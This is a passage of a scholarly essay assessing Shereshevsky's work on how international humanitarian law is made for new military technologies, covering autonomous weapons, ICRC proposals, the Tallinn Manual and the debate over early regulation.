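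The form of the ICRC paper fits Shereshevsky's description well. More than thirty of its 91 footnotes cite the ICRC's own study of customary law, so one non-binding text supports another. The ICRC also cites the GGE on LAWS and a 2022 statement by 70 states, neither of them binding, to show that IHL requires human judgement. In March 2026 it issued a new edition with an executive summary, which helps diplomats with little time. In August, a few months before the review conference, the UN and the ICRC renewed their call for the two bans, as JURIST reported in *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

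Of the ICRC's two proposed bans, the one closer to existing law got further. Antonio Coco, a lawyer at the University of Essex, summarised the GGE's May 2025 draft in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025). The draft prohibited weapons whose effects their operators cannot anticipate or control as IHL requires, which is close to the ICRC's first ban. Coco's summary mentions no ban on weapons that target people. The text that the GGE adopted in September 2026 contained neither ban. The first may have got further because governments accept a rule more readily when it looks like one they already have, or equally because they had less use for unpredictable weapons.

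### Declarations on military AI

Since 2023, governments have also produced several non-binding texts on military AI in general. The United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that year, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its topics include testing, training, legal review and the ability to switch a system off. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), which have produced calls to action. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, in which, as Coco explains, states recognised that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, from research to review after use.

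These texts support Shereshevsky's expectation that governments would turn to non-binding documents, but they fit his account of technique less well. Their drafters sought signatures and votes, and kept the wording general enough to get them, rather than trying to persuade lawyers with footnotes and detailed reasoning. Much of the American declaration is about good management rather than what the law requires. It might still affect the law later, if armies adopt its testing standards and lawyers come to treat them as part of the duty to take precautions before an attack. For now, the resolution gives a commander little help in deciding whether a particular strike is lawful.

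### Whether the techniques work

Shereshevsky assumes that micro-processes make a difference, but acknowledges that nobody has properly studied whether they do. This is the weakest part of his account. Drafters add footnotes and hold conferences because they believe these will persuade people, which isn't evidence that anyone was persuaded.

The closest test is *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), in which Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the first edition of the Tallinn Manual came out in 2013, to see whether states' behaviour showed acceptance of its rules. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept them. States also differed in how much they wanted legal certainty in cyberspace. But Efrony and Shany thought a growing need to respond jointly to cyberattacks might make governments more favourable to the rules.

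These findings should lower confidence in the techniques. Few informal texts have had as much expert work, review and publicity as the Tallinn Manual, yet its acceptance was still in doubt five years after the first edition. A state that has just suffered or carried out a cyberattack may prefer to keep the law vague, however well sourced a manual is.

However, the study is a limited test of Shereshevsky's argument. Its cases include the hacks of Sony Pictures in 2014 and of the US Democratic National Committee in 2016, neither of which was part of an armed conflict, so they bear more on peacetime rules than on IHL. The study also relies on what governments do and say in public, but Schmitt names government legal advisers as the Manual's main audience, and their advice is usually confidential. Finally, a study of one text cannot separate the effect of its form from that of its content. Separating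 them would require comparing texts that propose similar rules in different ways, or giving lawyers the same rule with and without the footnotes.

*Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Lianne Boer's reply to Efrony and Shany, opens with a remark that the first Tallinn Manual was meant to state the law as it was in June 2012. The second edition has a similar cut-off in June 2016. If states later behave differently, their behaviour alone does not show whether they are breaking the rules, whether they are changing them, or whether the experts were wrong from the start.

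Later events suggest that the Tallinn Manual can influence governments even when they reject its positions, so looking only for acceptance can miss some of its influence. In 2019 France expressly rejected the Tallinn experts' definition of a cyber attack because it depended too much on physical damage. A year later Schöndorf, speaking for Israel, insisted on physical damage. The two governments disagreed, but both were addressing a question that the Manual had brought to the attention of lawyers across the field.

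### Unequal influence

These techniques cost money, since a government needs specialised lawyers to write a long manual and a budget to fly foreign academics to a conference. Shereshevsky accepts that richer and more powerful states are therefore likely to dominate informal law-making. A poor state has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States, but it has no equivalent guarantee of influence over which articles law clerks read. If it lacks the staff to state its views, lawyers looking for customary law may find only the practice and legal opinions of wealthy countries.

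The talks on autonomous weapons partly contradict this picture. In *Norm-Making and the Global South* (2019), Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies how weapons norms develop, found that states of the global South participated substantially in the talks. Later events support her finding, since Brazil, Mexico and Panama helped lead the push for a protocol in 2026. In cyber law, the African Union adopted a common position in 2024 on behalf of its 55 members, which shows that states can share the work of writing such a text.

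States can take part in making the law without getting their way, as the supporters of a protocol found in Geneva. Such states can at least keep arguing through informal texts, which need no one's permission, although the United States can do the same and has far more lawyers.

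## What the article recommends and how others have used it

In *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies*, Shereshevsky advises on how to make rules for new weapons but takes no side on what those rules should be. Much of the advice is for people who want stricter protection for civilians. He thinks they should seek limits early, rely on informal texts while a technology is still changing, and read old rules broadly when they cannot get new ones. He also wants law-makers to weigh a technology's benefits along with its dangers.

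### Regulating early

One good reason for governments to wait before committing to a rule is that they do not yet know how armies will use the technology, so they cannot tell whether the rule would mostly restrain their enemies or themselves. A state with a small drone programme might back a ban on drone swarms today and discover in five years that swarms are its cheapest defence against a larger neighbour.

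Secrecy is another reason. Armies hide what their new weapons can do, and states often hide that they have carried out a cyber operation. A government cannot explain why a covert operation was lawful without admitting to it, so it usually says nothing. Secrecy also makes it harder to draft rules, because an ICRC lawyer writing about target-recognition software probably doesn't know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

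Shereshevsky still favours early regulation from a humanitarian standpoint, even if it is premature. Once a state has paid for a weapon and trained its army to fight with it, it has much more to lose from limits on that weapon. The early history of aerial bombing fits this pattern. In 1899, states meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships and aeroplanes looked militarily useful, and France, Germany and Russia, which had all accepted the first ban, did not sign the second.

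An early rule may also achieve little. The balloon ban did not prevent the air raids of the First World War. A more general objection is that people who regulate a weapon before they understand it may regulate the wrong thing. For example, a ban on weapons that attack without human approval would not cover software that picks targets for an officer who approves each one after a few seconds, even though the officer's judgement might have very little influence on the attack.

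For autonomous weapons, the early period may already be ending. In March 2026 the ICRC warned of a trend towards loosening the limits on where armies use these weapons and against what. It was also concerned about swarms and the use of AI in choosing targets. Waiting hasn't produced much clarity either. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports in *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (2025) that much remains uncertain, even though states have consistently discussed how IHL applies for a decade.

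That is a good argument against further delay, but it also shows how hard Shereshevsky's advice is to follow. Campaigners have sought a ban on autonomous weapons since 2012, well before most armies had such weapons, and the November 2026 conference in Geneva still did not agree to negotiate one. An early treaty would need the consent of the states that gain from waiting.

### Informal texts while the technology is changing

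Treaties are difficult to amend, so a treaty about a particular technology can remain in force after the conditions it was written for have changed. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor whose work Shereshevsky draws on, calls such treaties "jurisprudential space junk". Like dead satellites, they are no longer useful but can still get in the way.

The 1936 London Protocol on submarines is an example of a rule that did not suit the weapon. It normally requires a submarine to put the crew and passengers of a merchant ship in a place of safety before sinking it. A surface warship could take them aboard, but a submarine has little room and is easy to sink while it waits on the surface. The main naval powers largely ignored the rule in the Second World War, but it is still in force.

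Shereshevsky therefore prefers informal texts while a technology is developing quickly. The experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual published a second edition four years after the first, and no parliament had to ratify it. If a rule on target-recognition software were found to be based on a mistake about how the software works, the drafters of a manual or declaration could correct it fairly soon.

But governments can also easily drop or weaken an informal text, and they are most likely to want to when the weapon starts to win battles. This weakens Shereshevsky's case for acting early, which was that states resist limits once they have invested in a weapon. An early rule is therefore valuable mainly if it still holds after that investment, and a text that is easy to revise may not hold. The United States used the same point about flexibility in November 2026 to argue against a treaty.

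An informal text may still do some good if it influences which weapons an army buys, or if states follow it for long enough that it becomes customary law. These are stronger reasons to write one when no treaty is available than to prefer one when a treaty is possible.

Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer at the University of Geneva, suggests a way to combine the two in *How will international humanitarian law develop in the future?* (2022). States would adopt core obligations together, and each state and armed group would then work out the details for itself and publish them. For autonomous weapons, states might agree that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, while each army set and published its own limits on how long the weapon may operate. An army could update its limits without reopening the agreement. It could also set very lax limits, though other states could at least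 see and criticise them.

### New rules or reinterpretation

Where new formal rules cannot be achieved, Shereshevsky is willing to rely on far-reaching interpretations of existing ones. How far those interpretations must go depends on the technology.

Shereshevsky finds that the old rules fit drones fairly well. A pilot who fires a missile from a remote control room has to identify the target and consider the harm to civilians, just as a pilot in a cockpit does. He cites Michael Schmitt, the Tallinn Manual's editor, who wrote that "very few legal issues" are unique to drones. The fierce arguments about American drone strikes were mostly about whom a state may kill and in which countries, and would have been much the same if the strikes had come from manned aircraft.

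Autonomous weapons are harder because the rules assume that a person makes the decisions. Lawyers have to work out how much control a person must keep, and who is responsible when the weapon kills people nobody meant to kill. If an autonomous weapon sank a ferry after misidentifying it as a warship, a court could find it difficult to convict the commander or the programmers of a war crime, which normally requires intent or recklessness. The commander may have had good reason to trust the weapon, and the programmers may have finished their work years before. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposed holding states responsible for such harm without proof that any individual acted criminally.

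Shereshevsky compares Crootof with Kristen Eichensehr, another American law professor, who wrote in 2015 that most rules of the law of war apply "most of the time to most new technologies". Crootof accepts this as a general statement but thinks that some features of autonomous weapons require states to "explicitly revise rules or create entirely new ones". Eichensehr's "most" leaves room for exceptions, so the question between them is whether autonomous weapons are one.

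Lawyers usually extend an old rule to a new case by analogy, but Crootof argues that none of the analogies for autonomous weapons brings in a set of rules that quite fits. If an autonomous weapon is like a missile, the law should look to the person who launched it, but this comparison understates how much the weapon does on its own. Comparing it to a soldier, a child soldier or a trained animal overstates its independence.

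The ICRC's starting point is closer to Eichensehr's, since it regards the existing rules as technology-neutral, meaning that they apply to any weapon, including those their drafters did not know about. By contrast, Craig Martin, an American law professor, asks in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025) whether IHL itself has to change. He complains that scholars have mostly discussed whether autonomous weapons can comply with existing principles, or whether a treaty should restrict them, and have neglected how the principles might need adapting.

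His example is the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC reads the rule broadly, as requiring the user to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make. This kind of interpretation can support the claim that the weapon's use must be limited in time and area, but it cannot easily justify a specific number of hours.

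The best objection to far-reaching interpretation is that it can amount to making new law without the consent of the states it is supposed to bind. Renblad (2023) gives this warning in *International Humanitarian Law, Technology & Warfare*, but also sees reinterpretation as a possible way to fill gaps. Governments that ratified a rule in 1977 can fairly say that they did not agree to everything a later lawyer finds in it. If they reject the new reading, the lawyer may only have created a dispute about a rule that used to be fairly clear. Governments can also use reinterpretation to loosen the rules, as Israel's arguments about cyber attacks showed.

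### Fear of technology

Shereshevsky also worries that law-makers will pay too much attention to the dangers of new weapons. He cites *Terrified by Technology* (2022), in which Steve Calandrillo and Nolan Anderson argue that biases distort how the law responds to new technologies, and he mentions the hostile machines of science fiction. If an autonomous weapon could tell a bus from a troop carrier more reliably than a frightened soldier can, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. Military lawyers made a similar objection when Human Rights Watch first called for a ban, arguing that it was far too early to give up weapons that might harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

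Shereshevsky had already written about another form of this fear in a 2021 article on enhanced soldiers. According to a summary on the University of Haifa's *New Military Technologies* page, he argued that the law should not allow an enemy to treat these soldiers more harshly because of their abilities. People who see a soldier with implants as less than human might be tempted to allow such treatment.

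Shereshevsky offers little evidence that fear affects the debate on autonomous weapons. He concedes that surveying all the literature would be very challenging, and gives one example, a 2020 Human Rights Watch survey of governments' positions. Most states in that survey stressed the dangers of the weapons, and only a minority discussed possible benefits.

The survey covered 97 countries, but Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and organised the material around bans and human control. Governments had also made many of the statements at UN meetings held because of concern about these weapons. A government that saw military benefits had little reason to describe them there.

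Shereshevsky's own theory that states without a technology want strict rules also explains the pattern, without appealing to fear. Most states don't have advanced autonomous weapons, so we should expect most to talk about the dangers. Emphasizing danger doesn't show bias either, because the weapons may really be dangerous. An experiment would provide better evidence of bias if people judged the same civilian deaths more harshly when a machine caused them than when a soldier did.

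Shereshevsky's advice to weigh the benefits is sensible and does not depend on the survey, but it is hard to reconcile with his advice to regulate early. Nobody can measure how many civilians a weapon spares before armies have used it. Regulators who ban it early give up those benefits based on a guess, but if they wait for the data, armies have time to become attached to the weapon.

Law-makers can reduce the conflict by making early rules narrow. For example, they could ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict, while allowing systems that shoot down incoming missiles. They could also give a ban an expiry date. William Crozier, an American delegate, proposed the five-year limit on the balloon ban because he thought future aircraft might strike accurately enough to save lives. But as 1907 showed, governments can just as easily lift such a ban because the weapon has proved useful, and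 they will be tempted to claim that it has proved humane.

### How others have used the article

The article seems to have received little attention. Renblad cites it once, for the claim that drones, directed-energy weapons and lethal robots threaten human dignity and raise normative questions for international law, which is not close to Shereshevsky's main argument. Renblad also discusses similar themes without citing him, describing the move from treaties to informal law-making and listing "uncertainty, secrecy, technological skepticism" among the reasons why states hesitate to give their views on existing law. Renblad does not dispute his conclusions. Sassòli, writing in the same issue of the *Review*, cites *Back in the Game* instead.

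Renblad relies on the same Human Rights Watch survey but reads it very differently, as showing a consensus among states for banning fully autonomous weapons. Renblad treats that consensus as evidence of *opinio juris*, the acceptance of a rule as law, which customary law requires. The survey does not support this, since only 30 of the 97 countries had called for a ban, and a state that calls for a new ban may also believe that existing law does not contain one. Still, the example fits Shereshevsky's account of informal law-making, because a scholar was using a campaigning organisation's survey as evidence of binding law within three years of its publication.

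### His later work

Shereshevsky developed his interest in academics as law-makers with David Hughes. Their *State-Academic Lawmaking* (2023) examines articles that appear to be independent scholarship but come from authors with close ties to a government whose legal position they support. Such an article gives the government's position some of the scholar's reputation for neutrality.

One of their cases is a 2012 article in which Daniel Bethlehem, recently the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, proposed principles on when a state may use force in self-defence against armed groups abroad. Another is a 2015 article by Schmitt and John Merriam on how Israel chose its targets in the 2014 Gaza war. The Chinese case includes a very long critique by the Chinese Society of International Law of the arbitration award that rejected many of China's claims in the South China Sea. None of the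 three is about new technology, but they show that rival powers use the same method.

Bethlehem's article is the most useful example for judging whether the method works. American, British and Australian officials later adopted its test for when an attack is imminent, which is a clearer sign of influence than the Tallinn Manual's mixed record. But Bethlehem had discussed the principles with government lawyers before publishing them, so the article may have given officials a respectable source for a view their governments already held, rather than changing their minds.

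In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Yuval Shany and Shereshevsky argue against autonomous weapons, even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier who finds an enemy conscript asleep may lawfully shoot him or leave him alone. Shany and Shereshevsky think this ability to show more restraint than the law requires is central to how the law regulates war, and that a machine programmed to obey the rules would lack it. They want both IHL and human rights law to require meaningful human control. They also consider how far their argument extends to other military AI, which armies already use extensively.

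This does not flatly contradict Shereshevsky's earlier warning about bans that lead to more deaths. If soldiers often spare people whom they could lawfully kill, a machine that never broke the law would save fewer lives than its legal record suggests. But soldiers also break the rules out of anger, fear or revenge, and they would continue to do so in an army that gave up autonomous weapons. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians overall, Shany and Shereshevsky's position would mean accepting more civilian deaths to preserve human discretion. In the 2022 article, Shereshevsky told law-makers to take this kind of harm into account.
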